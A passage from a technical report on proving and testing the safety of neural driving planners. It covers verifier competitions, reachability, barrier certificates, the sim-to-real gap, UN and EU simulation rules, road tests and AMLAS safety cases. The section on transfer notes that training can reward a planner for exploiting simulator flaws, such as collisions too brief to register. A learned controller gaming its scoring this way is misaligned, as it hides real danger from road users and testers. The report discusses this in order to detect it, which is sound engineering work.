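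In the low-sun turn, the true gap was about 5 seconds, but the perceived gap was 6.3 seconds, which is inside the proved range, so the toy planner would wait. If glare had reduced the perceived speed to 35 km/h, the perceived gap would have been 7.2 seconds and the planner would have turned. This would not contradict the proof, because the proof is about the number the network receives, which may differ from the true gap.

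### From ACAS Xu to large image networks

Researchers have long tested verifiers on ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system. Each of its 45 networks has 300 neurons, takes five numbers describing the aircraft, and chooses among five turn advisories. Checking ten properties across these networks gives 186 problems. The original runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports that three tools have now solved all 186 with a limit of 116 seconds per problem. The overall winner, α,β-CROWN, often needed about two seconds.

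The properties held in 139 cases and failed in 47. A failure comes with a counterexample, a specific input that breaks the property, which can give the developer something to fix.

The table shows how α,β-CROWN did on ACAS Xu and on some other problems from the competition.

| Networks | Parameters | Inputs | Proved | Counterexample | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
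| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic-sign recognition | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,000 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| CIFAR-100 photo classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| VGGNet16 photo classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The largest network has the best record, so whether a proof succeeds depends on the kind of network and the size of the input set as well as the size of the network. Each image problem tests whether small changes to the pixels of a single picture can change the network's answer, and some of the VGGNet16 problems involve changing only one pixel. Every traffic-sign problem that any tool solved ended in a counterexample.

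Verifiers also make mistakes. On the main problems, the organisers marked at least one answer as wrong or unsupported for eight of the thirteen tools, including one answer from the winner. On the vision transformers, ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems, compared with 123 for α,β-CROWN. ACT's method may be better, but a false proof would be hard to catch because the α,β-CROWN team, which proposed these problems, had filtered out most of those with counterexamples.

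Rounding errors can also affect verification results. On 50 adaptive cruise control problems, α,β-CROWN reported 34 proofs and 16 counterexamples, while two other tools each found 17 counterexamples, so the tools must have disagreed on at least one problem. None lost points. The rules give full credit for a counterexample that breaks the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, since the same network can produce slightly different outputs in different software. An assessor should therefore ask for a safety margin larger than the rounding error, and preferably for a proof that a second, simpler program can check. The organisers hope to require such proofs eventually.

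### Following the car through time

Closed-loop reachability extends the bounds from one output to a whole manoeuvre. The verifier starts with a set of possible states, calculates a set that contains every state the car could be in one step later, and repeats. If none of these sets contains an unsafe state, the car is safe from every state in the first set, for as many steps as the verifier calculated.

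Suppose a car is between 10 and 11 metres from a stop line. Once a second, its controller sets the speed in metres per second to half the distance remaining to a point 1 metre before the line. The car achieves this speed to within 0.1 metres per second. If d is the distance to the line, then one second later it is

0.5d + 0.5, plus or minus 0.1.

The possible distances shrink from 10–11 metres to 5.4–6.1, then to 3.1–3.65, and the car never reaches the line.

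A cruder verifier might bound the speed and the distance separately. After one second it would put the distance at 4.9–6.6 metres, because it allows for a car at 10 metres that drives at the speed meant for 11. The error feeds into the next step and grows. After four seconds the lower bound is −1.75 metres, so the verifier can't rule out that the car has crossed the line. Real verifiers limit this growth by bounding several steps together or by splitting the starting set, but both take more computing time.

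### Barrier certificates

A barrier certificate proves safety without following the car step by step. It is a function h of the car's state that meets three conditions:

- h is zero or more in every starting state.
- h is negative in every unsafe state.
- If h is zero or more now, it will be zero or more after the next step, whatever the permitted disturbances.

The car starts with h at zero or more, and by the last condition h stays at zero or more at every later step. Since h is negative in every unsafe state, the car never reaches one. This argument holds for any number of steps, whereas reachability covers only a fixed number.

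For the car approaching the stop line, h = d − 0.5 works. h is at least 9.5 at the start and negative once the car reaches the line. If d is at least 0.5 metres now, d will be at least 0.25 + 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.65 metres a second later, so the last condition also holds.

For a complicated vehicle nobody can guess h, so researchers train a second network to represent it. The conditions must then hold at every state, not just those in the training data. Nath, Yin and Chou (2025), in *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners*, tested a barrier trained to meet the conditions only at sampled states, and only 46.4 percent of 1,000 simulated runs stayed safe. Checking the conditions everywhere is possible for small systems. The 2026 competition included 12 such problems, for control tasks with two to six state variables and networks of 1,000 to 4,000 parameters. The best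 tools proved six and found counterexamples to the other six.

### Training a network to be provable

An ordinary safety penalty affects only situations that come up in training. Certified training instead penalises the worst output the bounds allow anywhere in a region around each training example. It is the strongest form of trained-in safety because training directly improves the quantity the proof later uses.

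In the toy planner, ordinary training would see a highest score of −0.25 and find nothing wrong. Certified training with interval bounds would see 0.5 and keep adjusting the weights. It might arrive at

score = 0.5 × max(0, g − 3) − 2,

which also turns only for gaps above 7 seconds. For this planner, interval bounds give the exact maximum of −0.25, and the proof takes one line.

Training a network to withstand small input changes makes it less accurate. Ladner and colleagues list results for networks that sort small photos into ten classes, a task on which ordinarily trained networks are well over 90 percent accurate. One network, trained to withstand changes of up to 2/255 of the brightness range in every pixel, classified 84 percent of test photos correctly, and the verifier could prove the answer stable for 66 percent. For changes of up to 8/255, the figures were about 57 and 35 percent.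 Even with networks trained this way, 2,994 of 60,000 proof attempts were unfinished after 1,000 seconds.

A planner that lost that much accuracy could become less safe overall, since it would make more mistakes on ordinary images in exchange for guarantees about slightly altered ones. The tradeoff is probably better for a planner with only a few inputs, but the photo results can't show how much better.

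Developers can also choose a network that is easier to verify. Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, trained large steering networks, taught smaller ones to copy them, and verified only the smaller ones. For the same number of neurons, deeper networks had bounds 2.3 to 3.7 times looser than wider ones.

### Steering through fog and low sun

Proofs about driving networks are rare. Guan and colleagues found in their August 2026 survey that the public evidence for end-to-end driving consists mostly of benchmark scores and that formal verification is much less developed. They excluded proprietary systems that disclose too little to compare, so companies may have unpublished proofs.

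The steering networks of Ghalan and colleagues are among the few end-to-end examples. The four networks have 5,152 to 101,888 neurons and turn a camera image into a steering angle for a vehicle moving at a constant 20 mph in the CARLA simulator. Two were trained only in clear conditions, and two also in fog, at night and in low sun.

To describe low sun mathematically, the researchers rendered the same view in clear conditions and in low sun. The input set X contains every blend of the two images, from no low sun to full strength. This replaces thousands of unknown pixels with one unknown number, whose range they split into 16 pieces. At points along the route, the verifier calculates how far the blend could shift the steering from its clear-weather value. A network passes if the average shift along the route is too small to push the car out of its lane. Each calculation takes a few minutes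 on one graphics processor.

On the highway, the verification results matched the test drives in all six combinations of network and bad conditions. On a city arterial road, they matched in four of six. Both mismatches came from one network, trained in all four conditions, which stayed in lane in fog and at night but failed verification for both. The proof also covers fog or darkness that varies along the road, which the test drives did not include.

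For one network trained only in clear conditions, full-strength low sun shifted the calculated steering by 37 percent of the limit, but a 60 percent blend, which nobody drove, shifted it by 187 percent. Checking only the full-strength image would have passed the network, yet the car left its lane on every lap at full strength. Failing the network was therefore correct, but the peak at 60 percent doesn't explain why the car left its lane at full strength, where the calculated shift was well within the limit.

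This suggests that the average shift is an imperfect measure of danger. Large errors to the left and right can cancel out, and the limit depends on how long a steering error lasts, which the researchers fitted to their highway drives. The calculation also uses steering in clear conditions as its baseline, even if that steering is poor. One network passed verification for low sun on the arterial road although its car had strayed 2.19 feet from the lane centre, the entire margin. The car had already strayed 1.30 feet in clear conditions.

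The bounds on the steering output are proven, but whether that steering keeps the car in its lane is only estimated. A real road at half-strength glare may also look different from a blend of two rendered images.

### A verified controller behind an unverified planner

Nath and colleagues prove something about motion, but not about the planner. They work with generative motion planners, which are networks that produce a whole path at once and often have millions of parameters. Closed-loop verification works only for networks with up to a few hundred neurons. When they tried it on a planner with 756 neurons, the calculated sets grew without limit even though the actual paths stayed bounded.

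They therefore use the planner only to generate candidate paths. Before deployment, they sample a path and give it to a tracking controller, a small separate network that steers the robot along any path it receives. In most tests this controller has two layers of eight neurons. The verifier then calculates the set of places the robot could be at each of 100 steps, for every starting state in a small box and every disturbance up to a set size. If all these sets avoid the obstacles and the last one lies within the goal, they add the path to a library of verified paths.

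In operation, the planner proposes a new path, and the robot follows the closest path in the library instead. As the library grows, the substitute gets closer to the proposal. If one sample in a hundred is close enough to the proposed path, a library of 300 samples has a 95 percent chance of containing a good substitute.

| Simulated vehicle | Time to verify one path |
|---|---|
| Wheeled robot | 101 seconds |
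| Quadcopter moving in a vertical plane | 123 seconds on average |
| Quadcopter in three dimensions | 2,153 seconds |

The last figure is 36 minutes of calculation for 5 seconds of flight. The benefit was clear, however. When the planar quadcopter executed paths from one planner directly, 78.5 percent of runs were safe. With the tracking controller the share rose to 94.4 percent, and for the verified paths the proof covers every run within its assumptions. In another test, a million random simulations found only seven collisions, while the calculated set overlapped the obstacle straight away. (An overlap is a warning and not proof of a collision, because the set also contains states the robot can't reach.)

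The tracking controller and the library together are a runtime safeguard. They replace the planner's path on every run, and the proof would still hold if the planner produced nonsense. The controller alone is not a runtime monitor, since it follows a path without judging it. The arrangement resembles Simplex, except that the neural planner only chooses among manoeuvres that engineers have already verified. A developer who used it in a car could make a good safety argument, but could not argue that the planner is safe because of its training.

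The safeguard would also depend on perception, because the proof assumes that the system's estimates of the robot's starting state and the obstacles' positions are correct. Once the sets have been computed, comparing them with a new arrangement of obstacles takes about 0.12 seconds, which may be fast enough when the obstacle is a parked van. In the unprotected turn, the environment changes during the manoeuvre, a case that Nath and colleagues leave to future work.

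### Pedestrians, other drivers and tyres

To prove that a planner brakes for every pedestrian, a developer would have to define the set of camera images that contain a pedestrian. No formula for this set exists. Small changes to one photo are easy to define, but they cover only scenes that look almost exactly like it. Allowing larger changes does not help. Ghalan and colleagues point out that a set large enough to include a night-time version of the scene also includes images that no camera could produce.

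A second network that generates images can stand in for the missing definition. In one set of competition problems, a generator produces images of a vehicle ahead at a chosen distance, and the task is to determine whether another network estimates that distance correctly for every image in a small range. The best tools proved 8 of the 21 cases and found counterexamples in 12. These proofs cover only images the generator can produce, which may not include, for example, a pedestrian in a dark coat at dusk.

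Proofs also need to assume a limit on what other drivers do. Suppose the planner turns with a gap of 7 seconds. An oncoming car at 50 km/h is then 97 metres away, and at a steady speed it covers 76 metres in the 5.5 seconds that the turn takes. If it accelerates at more than about 1.4 metres per second squared throughout, it arrives before the turn is finished. To allow for 2 metres per second squared, an ordinary rate for a car, the planner would have to wait for a gap of 7.7 seconds. Without a limit on acceleration, no gap can be proved safe, so the developer has to choose a limit and justify it with traffic data.

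The safety proof also depends on the vehicle model. For the car at the stop line, it assumed that the speed was never wrong by more than 0.1 metres per second. If the error can reach 0.6 on a wet road, the same controller can let the car end up almost 0.2 metres over the line. The proof is still mathematically valid, but it doesn't apply on that road because the error can exceed the assumed limit.

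### Proofs over object lists

Many of these difficulties come from camera images. A developer can avoid them by proving properties of a planner that receives a list of objects, with a position and speed for each, like the one ACAS Xu receives for aircraft. "Every oncoming car with a gap under 7 seconds" is then easy to define. Because the list needn't include colour, the proof also rules out some odd failures that tests could miss, such as waiting for a grey car but not for a white van.

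Such a proof narrows what remains to be tested. Once the 7-second rule is proved, the planner can enter a gap that is too short only if perception misplaces the other car or underestimates its speed by more than the 21 percent worked out earlier. The developer still has to show that such errors are rare enough, which takes as much statistical evidence as before. But every oncoming car in a recorded drive can test perception, whether or not the test car was turning, so the evidence accumulates much faster than from turns alone.

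Recertifying the planner after retraining also takes less work. If only the planning network changes, the perception evidence still applies, and the developer can rerun the proof in minutes or hours. A failed rerun can identify a specific case that the new version gets wrong, before any car has driven with it.

End-to-end systems benefit least from these proofs. Some produce an object list internally, but the planned path may also depend on image features that bypass the list. In that case, a proof over the list doesn't cover the whole planner. The developer could force all planning to go through the list, but the planner would then lose the extra detail that was one reason for building an end-to-end system.

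## When safety learned in simulation carries over to real roads

A proof about a neural planner or a simulated failure rate applies to a real road only as far as the road behaves like the model behind it. The planner also learned to drive in such a model. Any difference between the model and the road, which engineers call the sim-to-real gap, can therefore make the planner less safe and hide the problem from the people testing it.

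### Six conditions for transfer

The simulator has to contain the situations that cause collisions. Causes it can't reproduce, such as low sun, limit what training can achieve, much as shared causes of failure limit a monitor. A planner that starts with one potentially fatal error in 10,000 hours can reach one in 10 million only if these missing causes account for at most 0.1 percent of its errors, even if training removes all the others. Developers can check this by collecting takeovers, near misses and crash reports that they didn't use to build the simulator, and counting how many the simulator can reproduce. To show that it misses fewer than 1 in 1,000, it would have to reproduce about 3,000 such events without a miss.

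The simulated car must also move like the real one. If the real car accelerates 10 percent less strongly, a turn that takes 5.5 seconds in simulation takes 5.8 seconds on the road. Computing delays matter too. In *TreeIRL*, Tomov, Lee and colleagues (2025) at the driverless-car company Motional paired one planner with two programs that smooth its path. In simulation, the two versions braked suddenly about equally often, 0.29 and 0.27 times per run. On the road in Las Vegas, the car braked suddenly every 0.6 miles with the slower program and every 1.49 miles with the faster one. The researchers suspect that the planner ran several times while the slower program was still calculating. Each time, it would have planned as if the car had carried out its last command, and so requested harder braking.

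Simulated road users must react realistically, but many simulators only replay recorded traffic, which can't respond to the test car. In Motional's more detailed simulations, recorded cars ran into the back of the test car 0.16 to 0.28 times per run, depending on the planner. Tomov and colleagues read these collisions as a sign of slow driving rather than danger. They also note that training on replayed traffic can make a planner too cautious about being hit from behind, while training with simple reactive cars can remove that caution altogether. Developers can check a driver model against recordings from junctions not used to fit it. The check is weakest for manoeuvres that people rarely make, like the tight entries at the Aachen roundabout, because few recordings show how others respond to them.

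Simulated perception errors have to match real ones in both size and duration. Suppose a simulator adds an independent random error of about 20 percent to each speed measurement, ten times a second. Averaging over one second reduces the typical error to about 6 percent, so the planner can learn to rely on averages. In low sun, a real camera may underestimate the speed by 20 percent in every image, and averaging doesn't remove that error.

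The events that training penalises must match real harm. Developers can apply the penalty to recorded crashes and near misses and check whether the most harmful ones get the worst scores. This check would have missed the flaw in Sisask and colleagues' stop-line penalty, because human drivers seldom swing into the oncoming lane to avoid a stop line, so people also have to watch samples of the planner's own driving.

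Finally, the planner must not depend on flaws in the simulator. If the software checks for overlapping vehicles ten times a second, it can miss a collision in which two vehicles overlap for only 0.05 seconds, and training will then reward passing that closely. Paired runs with human drivers may never reveal the flaw, because people don't drive that way. Developers can test for this by changing details that shouldn't matter, such as the time between checks, or by moving the planner to another simulator. Motional built its own version of Cusumano-Towner and colleagues' self-play planner and tested it in nuPlan, where it left the drivable area in 11 percent of scenarios, compared with 1 to 3 percent for the other planners. The original code wasn't available, so the fault may lie in Motional's copy, but the team didn't take that planner onto the road.

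### How small errors add up

The total variation distance between two probability distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. Suppose the simulated and real distributions of the car's next state differ by at most e in this distance, whatever state the car is in and whatever the planner does.

Imagine running a simulated drive and a real one side by side from the same starting state. Probability theory allows us to pair their random events so that both drives reach the same next state with a probability of at least 1 − e. The chance that they separate at any point in T steps is then at most

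1 − (1 − e)^T ≤ Te.

If they never separate, either both drives contain a collision or neither does. The two collision probabilities therefore differ by at most Te.

An hour at 10 steps a second has 36,000 steps. If the simulated planner never collides and the whole allowance of 1 in 10 million goes to simulation error, then

e ≤ (1/10,000,000) / 36,000 ≈ 2.8 × 10⁻¹²,

or about 2.8 in a trillion. No practical test can show this. Consider just one possible difference, an event that happens on real roads with that probability at each step and never happens in the simulator. By the zero-failure formula, ruling it out takes about 1.1 trillion real steps, or 30 million hours. Validating the simulator this strictly would take at least as much real driving as testing the planner directly. Even a remarkably good simulator, with an error of one in a million per step, would allow the real collision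 probability to be 3.6 percentage points higher per hour.

The bound is also very pessimistic, because it treats every difference as potentially fatal. If the simulated car always stops exactly one millimetre short of where the real one stops, the total variation distance is 1, the largest possible value, although nobody could notice the difference. A planner that fails to meet the bound may still be safe, but the developer needs another way to show it.

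### Weaker claims

Engineers can instead make a claim about margins. Suppose they perform 300 turns on a test track, repeat each in simulation, and find that the time margin never differs by more than 0.5 seconds. With 95 percent confidence, fewer than 1 in 100 turns under the same conditions would differ by more. If the planner always keeps a margin of 1.5 seconds in simulation, it will have at least 1 second left in 99 of every 100 real turns. The remaining turn could have a much larger error, so this evidence still falls far short of supporting a claim about 10 million turns.

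Developers can also make the simulator harsher than the road, with less grip, stronger glare and drivers who brake later. If it is harsher in every way that matters, the simulated collision rate is an upper limit on the real one. This is hard to arrange because the same change can make one situation more dangerous and another safer. For example, an oncoming driver who speeds up endangers a car that has already started to turn, but clears the junction sooner for a car that has waited.

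A developer can use simulation as evidence only for the conditions in which engineers have validated the simulator, and use real driving as evidence for the rest. Suppose the rest makes up 1 percent of driving and is allotted half of the total allowance, which is one fatal collision in 10 million hours of all driving. The planner may then cause one fatal collision in 200,000 hours of those conditions, which takes 600,000 collision-free hours to demonstrate. A hundred cars that each spent ten hours a day in those conditions would need 600 days. They would need longer if the conditions were ones like low sun, which doesn't last ten hours a day. The developer could instead exclude the conditions from the ODD. Both options depend on the simulator being right about the other 99 percent.

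A simulator can be less accurate if it is used only to compare planners. If it underestimates two planners' failure rates by the same factor, it will still rank them correctly, so it can help a developer decide which version to test on the road. Simulation can also raise an assessor's prior confidence in a planner, which reduces the amount of real driving required by the earlier Bayesian calculation.

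### Validating a simulator

Engineers first have to decide how much error they can accept for the purpose. In the unprotected turn, the planner waits for a gap of 7 seconds and needs 5.5 to get clear, so it can underestimate an approaching car's speed by up to 21 percent and still clear the junction in time. If its own car takes 5.8 seconds on a real road, that margin falls to 17 percent, so two errors that are acceptable separately may be unacceptable together.

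The engineers then make paired runs. They drive the turn on a track with another car approaching at a set speed, and record the commands, the movements of both cars and the raw sensor data. After building the same scene in the simulator, they compare one part at a time:

- Motion: They feed the recorded commands into the vehicle model and compare positions, speeds and the time it takes to clear the junction.
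- Sensors: They run the car's perception on the recorded and the simulated images, and compare how often it misses the other car and how large and long-lasting its speed errors are.
- Road users: They compare how simulated and real drivers brake, speed up or give way after the same move by the turning car. For this they need recordings from public roads, because a hired driver who expects the turn won't react like a stranger.

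Next, the engineers test the parts together, with the planner in control. They should repeat each scene many times in both simulation and reality, then compare how often the car turns and how small its margins get. Individual runs don't have to match moment by moment, since a tiny difference can make the planner wait instead of go. Averages can hide important errors, so the engineers should also compare the worst runs.

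Engineers can't use the same runs to adjust the simulator and to show that it is accurate, so they need to set some aside for checking it, preferably from different junctions and different weather.

The last step is to write down the limits of the simulator's use. For example, engineers might approve it for speeds up to 60 km/h and for a sun at least 15 degrees above the horizon. Simulated turns with a lower sun would then not support any claim about such turns on real roads, however many were run. Engineers would need new paired runs if they changed the camera or tyres, or if a retrained planner drove in ways the old runs didn't cover.

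### What the UN and EU rules require

UN News reports that virtual testing tools must meet "strict credibility criteria" under the new UN rules. Elliot London describes the draft criteria in *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement*. Under the draft Global Technical Regulation (GTR), manufacturers have to state the scope, limitations, assumptions and sources of uncertainty of each simulation toolchain, which is a set of simulation programs that work together. They also have to estimate its numerical errors and explain any discrepancies between simulated and real results. London works for rFpro, a company that sells driving simulators, and his title overstates the rules' legal force, since the GTR binds no manufacturer until a country adopts it.

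The draft set no minimum for realism or accuracy, only a principle that quality should be proportionate to risk. London thinks the drafters probably avoided an accuracy threshold because a simulator's accuracy depends so much on how people configure it. An industry group at the standards body ASAM is trying to develop common measures.

According to GlobalAutoRegs, one of the June 2026 amendments to the GTR created a new paragraph (5.2.1.8.1), under which a manufacturer must record what each toolchain covers and where it falls short. This could decide whether simulated low-sun turns count as evidence. The assessor can disregard those turns if the manufacturer lists glare as a limitation, or ask for the paired runs if the manufacturer claims that the simulator covers glare. But manufacturers can list only the limitations they know about.

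The EU's rules for fully automated vehicles are more detailed. The original 2022 text on EUR-Lex requires the manufacturer to choose measures for comparing simulated and real results, and to justify the difference it tolerates between them. It must identify the parameters that affect the results most, work out how uncertainty in the inputs and models carries through to the results, and add safety margins to match. It must also store every toolchain version that produced data for certification. The assessment ends by defining an "envelope" in which the simulator may support approval. The authority reviews the documents and may run physical tests of its own. (The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended these rules in March, so applicants should work from the current text.)

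These are sensible engineering requirements, but they let the manufacturer set the most important number, the accuracy threshold. The text also allows validation to consist of "one or more" of several options, including tests of separate models, so a manufacturer could validate its vehicle and sensor models separately and miss how their errors add up. The manufacturer must also choose enough validation scenarios to ensure that the toolchain performs the same way outside them, which no finite set of runs can guarantee.

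UN guidance may settle some of these points. GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026) lists simulation credibility among its subjects. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the responsible working party sent a revised version to WP.29 in September, and that WP.29 will consider it in November 2026 and may adopt it in March 2027.

Assessors may run some of their own confirmatory tests in simulation too. According to a GlobalAutoRegs summary, the European Commission proposed explanatory text in April under which such tests should stay within the toolchain's scope and capability. If assessors use the manufacturer's simulator, though, they can confirm the reported results but can't detect the simulator's errors from these tests.

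### Closing the gap

Developers often use domain randomisation, which randomly varies friction, lighting, delays and sensor errors during training so that real conditions are more likely to fall within the range. This can make the planner too cautious. If the turn takes between 5 and 6.5 seconds in training and the planner can't tell which to expect, it has to wait for an 8-second gap to keep its margin of 1.5 seconds. Varying friction also won't prepare the planner for other conditions, such as glare.

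A newer method has outperformed domain randomisation, though only on small robots. *XAI-Guided Fourier Domain Generalisation for Pure-Simulation Sim-to-Real Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used a network trained with domain randomisation to teach a second network, whose training also altered the frequency content of the camera images. The second network did better than its teacher in simulation and on physical tracks, where the robots, called Duckiebots, followed lanes and avoided obstacles. Neither network had trained on real images. The result suggests that varying what the network relies on may work better than varying everything, but it provides little evidence about driving in traffic.

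Other researchers avoid the need for realistic images. In *MILER*, Steinecker, Trescher and colleagues (2026) trained a network in a simulator that shows the surroundings as a labelled map from above. In the real vehicle, a separate perception network turns camera and lidar data into the same kind of map. This avoids having to simulate light, but the maps in the vehicle will contain perception errors, so training has to include realistic errors. *DriveZero* (2026) mixes recorded outputs from the car's own perception system into the training data for this reason. It also randomises widely, and its account of road use doesn't separate the effects of the two measures.

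For motion, *MILER* uses trajectory alignment, the method from *Dynamics-Decoupled Trajectory Alignment for Sim-to-Real Transfer in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025). The network drives a virtual vehicle, and the real one follows it instead of taking commands directly from the network. The 2025 paper reports that the two stayed close together without further training, and says the method should cope with changes in tyres, friction and weather. It leaves higher speeds and off-road driving to future work. This approach helps certification because engineers can measure on a track how closely the real vehicle follows, whatever the network has learned. On ice, however, the real vehicle may slide past the line where the virtual one stops.

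Developers can also reconstruct real scenes from recorded drives and train the planner in those. A reconstruction can include the glare at a particular junction, which a conventional simulator might leave out. It is most reliable close to the path the recording car took. Developers still have to model how other drivers would react if the planner drove differently from that car.

Fine-tuning continues the training with real data, which can correct errors in how the planner interprets images or predicts the car's motion. It is less likely to improve the avoidance of rare collisions. If a planner makes one potentially fatal error in 10,000 hours, 1,000 hours of real driving will contain 0.1 such errors on average. Fine-tuning could also make the planner forget emergency responses it learned only in simulation. The *MILER*, trajectory alignment and Duckiebot projects all deliberately avoid fine-tuning,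 so their results can't show how much it would help or harm.

### Road tests

In 2020, Błażej Osiński and colleagues drove a full-size car with a network trained in simulation by reinforcement learning, using real images only to train the part of the system that labels what the camera sees. *Sim2Real-AD* (2026) still describes such deployments as "very limited" for planners built on large pretrained models. It trains a planner in the CARLA simulator with the help of a vision-language model, which interprets images and text, then puts the planner into a full-scale vehicle without real-world training. It adapts the planner to the vehicle in separate steps, because direct deployment fails even when a planner performs well in simulation. It also offers a formal bound on the loss in performance, but any such bound depends on how well engineers can measure the differences between simulation and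 road.

Motional's tests give the most detailed comparison of simulated and real driving. Tomov and colleagues tested four planners on public roads in Las Vegas, with a safety driver and a test engineer in the car. Their own planner, TreeIRL, searches possible accelerations up to eight seconds ahead, penalising predicted collisions. A network trained on 1,360 hours of human driving then picks the most human-like of the best candidates. The other three planners were the search alone, an older planner called DriveIRL that chooses from a fixed set of manoeuvres, and DriveIRL with a safety filter.

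| Planner | Front collisions per 100 simulations | Road miles | Miles per safety takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| TreeIRL | 3 | 268.4 | 17.89 |
| Search alone | 4 | 115.8 | 7.68 |
| DriveIRL with filter | 3 | 87.9 | 6.76 |
| DriveIRL | 5 | 64.3 | 1.43 |

The simulator correctly ranked the worst planner last and the best one joint first, but it predicted the size of the difference much less accurately. DriveIRL had 1.7 times as many front collisions as TreeIRL in simulation, but 12.5 times as many takeovers per mile on the road. The order reversed for comfort. DriveIRL braked suddenly less often than TreeIRL in simulation but more than twice as often on the road, partly because the safety driver's takeovers involved sudden braking.

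The two safety measures aren't directly comparable, since a takeover is not a collision. When the researchers replayed takeovers in simulation, a substantial number did not end in a crash. They conclude that safety drivers sometimes intervene when a car only seems unsafe. That is plausible, but the replays would give the same result if the simulator missed crashes that would happen on real roads.

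TreeIRL had 15 takeovers in 268 miles, or about one every 17.9 miles. At 20 miles per hour, that is one about every 54 minutes. Fifteen takeovers are too few to estimate the rate precisely. If they were independent, the true rate could be between one every 11 miles and one every 32. None of the takeovers involved a car ahead or a car cutting in, and four involved traffic lights. The planner controlled only the car's speed along its lane, so the tests provide little evidence about choosing a gap in oncoming traffic.

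They also provide little information about training in simulation, because the version on the road didn't use the network Motional had trained by trial and error to guide the search. That network drove too cautiously, and using it to play out possible futures took more than half a second per plan, when the car needed a new plan every tenth of a second.

*DriveZero* describes a planner closer to the kind in question. The planner learned by self-play, without human demonstrations, and recorded drives supplied only the starting scenes and destinations. It has driven a small fleet in real traffic, with separate modules on the vehicle to detect objects, build a local map and provide the route. The evidence is a demonstration on a crowded city road, for which the paper gives no mileage or intervention count and doesn't describe a safety driver or any onboard check. The demonstration therefore shows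 that such a planner can drive in dense traffic, but not how often it fails.

None of these projects measures whether a planner's ability to avoid rare collisions carries over to the road when no safety driver or monitor can step in. A few research cars can't drive the 30 million hours needed to check the illustrative limit, and a safety driver prevents the collisions that researchers would need to count. Waymo's cars have driven much farther with no one at the wheel than these research cars have driven, but a separate layer checks each path.

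Model cars can collide without hurting anyone, so researchers can compare simulated and real collision rates. *Zero-Shot MARL Benchmark in the Cyber-Physical Mobility Lab* (2026) provides such a test with cars 22 centimetres long. Its example network was trained on about four million samples from four simulated cars at one intersection, and then controlled the physical cars without further training. Researchers could use a lab like this to check whether a collision rate of 1 in 100 manoeuvres in simulation is also about 1 in 100 in reality, but not to find out how well a full-size car's camera works in low sun or how strangers react to a turning car.

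## Assembling, assessing and maintaining the safety case

A developer whose planner has no runtime monitor may by now have a written gap rule, a record of the planner's training, millions of simulated turns, a few proofs and a set of paired track runs. No single item shows that the planner is safe on the road. The safety case has to explain how they support that claim together, in enough detail for an assessor to find any flaw in the argument.

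### The AMLAS method

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) describes a University of York method for arguing that a learned component is safe. Engineers first decide which of the vehicle's safety requirements the component must meet, then translate them into requirements they can measure on the network. They prepare data, train the network, verify it and install it in the vehicle. Each of these six stages produces documents and ends with a template argument that the developer fills in. AMLAS assumes that the vehicle's own safety requirements are correct. York's higher-level SACE guidance covers the whole system in eight stages (Lloyd's Register Foundation, *AAIP launch new guidance on the safety of autonomous systems*).

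AMLAS requires the engineers who verify the network to work independently of its developers and to keep the verification data from them. The method mainly addresses supervised learning, so *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts it to trial-and-error training. The adapted version replaces the datasets with a training plan, an internal test plan and a verification plan that the developers are not allowed to see.

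The approach was tested on a simulated wheeled robot that had to reach a goal before its energy ran out, while avoiding an obstacle and limiting its time in unsafe zones. During training, the robot lost 10 points for a collision and 0.1 for each step in an unsafe zone.

| | Reached the goal | Steps in unsafe zones | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement | at least 60% | at most 20 | at most 10% |
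| Developers' 1,000 trials | 60.2% | 15.9 on average | 7.6% |
| Verifiers' 500 random trials | 60.8% | 15.5 on average | 5.4% |
| Verifiers' 250 trials starting near the obstacle | 57.6% | 23.5 on average | 7.6% |

The robot passed its developers' tests and then failed two of the three requirements when the verifiers started it near the obstacle. Imrie and colleagues concluded that the team should revise its plans.

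An assessor could object even to the passes. The requirement limits every mission to 20 steps in unsafe zones, and many missions could exceed that limit even though the average is 15.5. A robot that reached the goal only 58 percent of the time would also score 60.2 percent or better in about one in 12 sets of 1,000 trials. The verifiers also used model checking, a mathematical analysis of a simplified model of the robot. The published formulas swap the codes for reaching the goal and hitting the obstacle, so as printed they require a collision rate of at least 60 percent. This is probably a printing error, because the reported results look sensible, but an assessor who reads only the conclusion of a safety case would miss an error that mattered.

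The last stage of AMLAS is the most awkward for a planner without a monitor, because it requires the vehicle to monitor the network's outputs and internal states during operation and respond acceptably when they are wrong. The response may be redundancy or a restricted mode of driving. According to a note to the first stage, redundancy from components that did not learn their behaviour can reduce what the developer has to prove about the network.

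A developer could try to meet the requirement inside the planner. In one AMLAS example, a pedestrian detector takes a majority vote over several camera frames, which corrects brief errors but not glare that lasts for the whole turn. Imrie and colleagues suggest that if a learned controller fails its deployment tests, the team might add a shield, which would be a monitor, to override it with a predefined safe action. AMLAS is only guidance, so a developer may depart from it, but must then justify doing so in the safety case.

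### A safety case without a monitor

Suppose the top claim is that release 1 of the planner, driving in one city at up to 60 km/h in any daylight, causes at most one fatal at-fault collision in 10 million hours. Six claims support it.

1. The requirement is complete: a planner that obeyed every written rule would stay within the limit. The evidence is a hazard analysis, checked against recorded crashes and near misses. Its weakness is the hazard that nobody listed.
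2. The training was adequate. The evidence is a log of the rewards, penalties and practice scenes, plus reviews of the planner's driving for behaviour that exploits the scoring. Good training practice still doesn't guarantee a good network.
3. The failure rate is low. The evidence is 30 million simulated hours without a fatal error, or fewer hours weighted by exposure, in scenarios the developers had not seen. A proof of the 7-second gap rule can help if the planner works from an object list.
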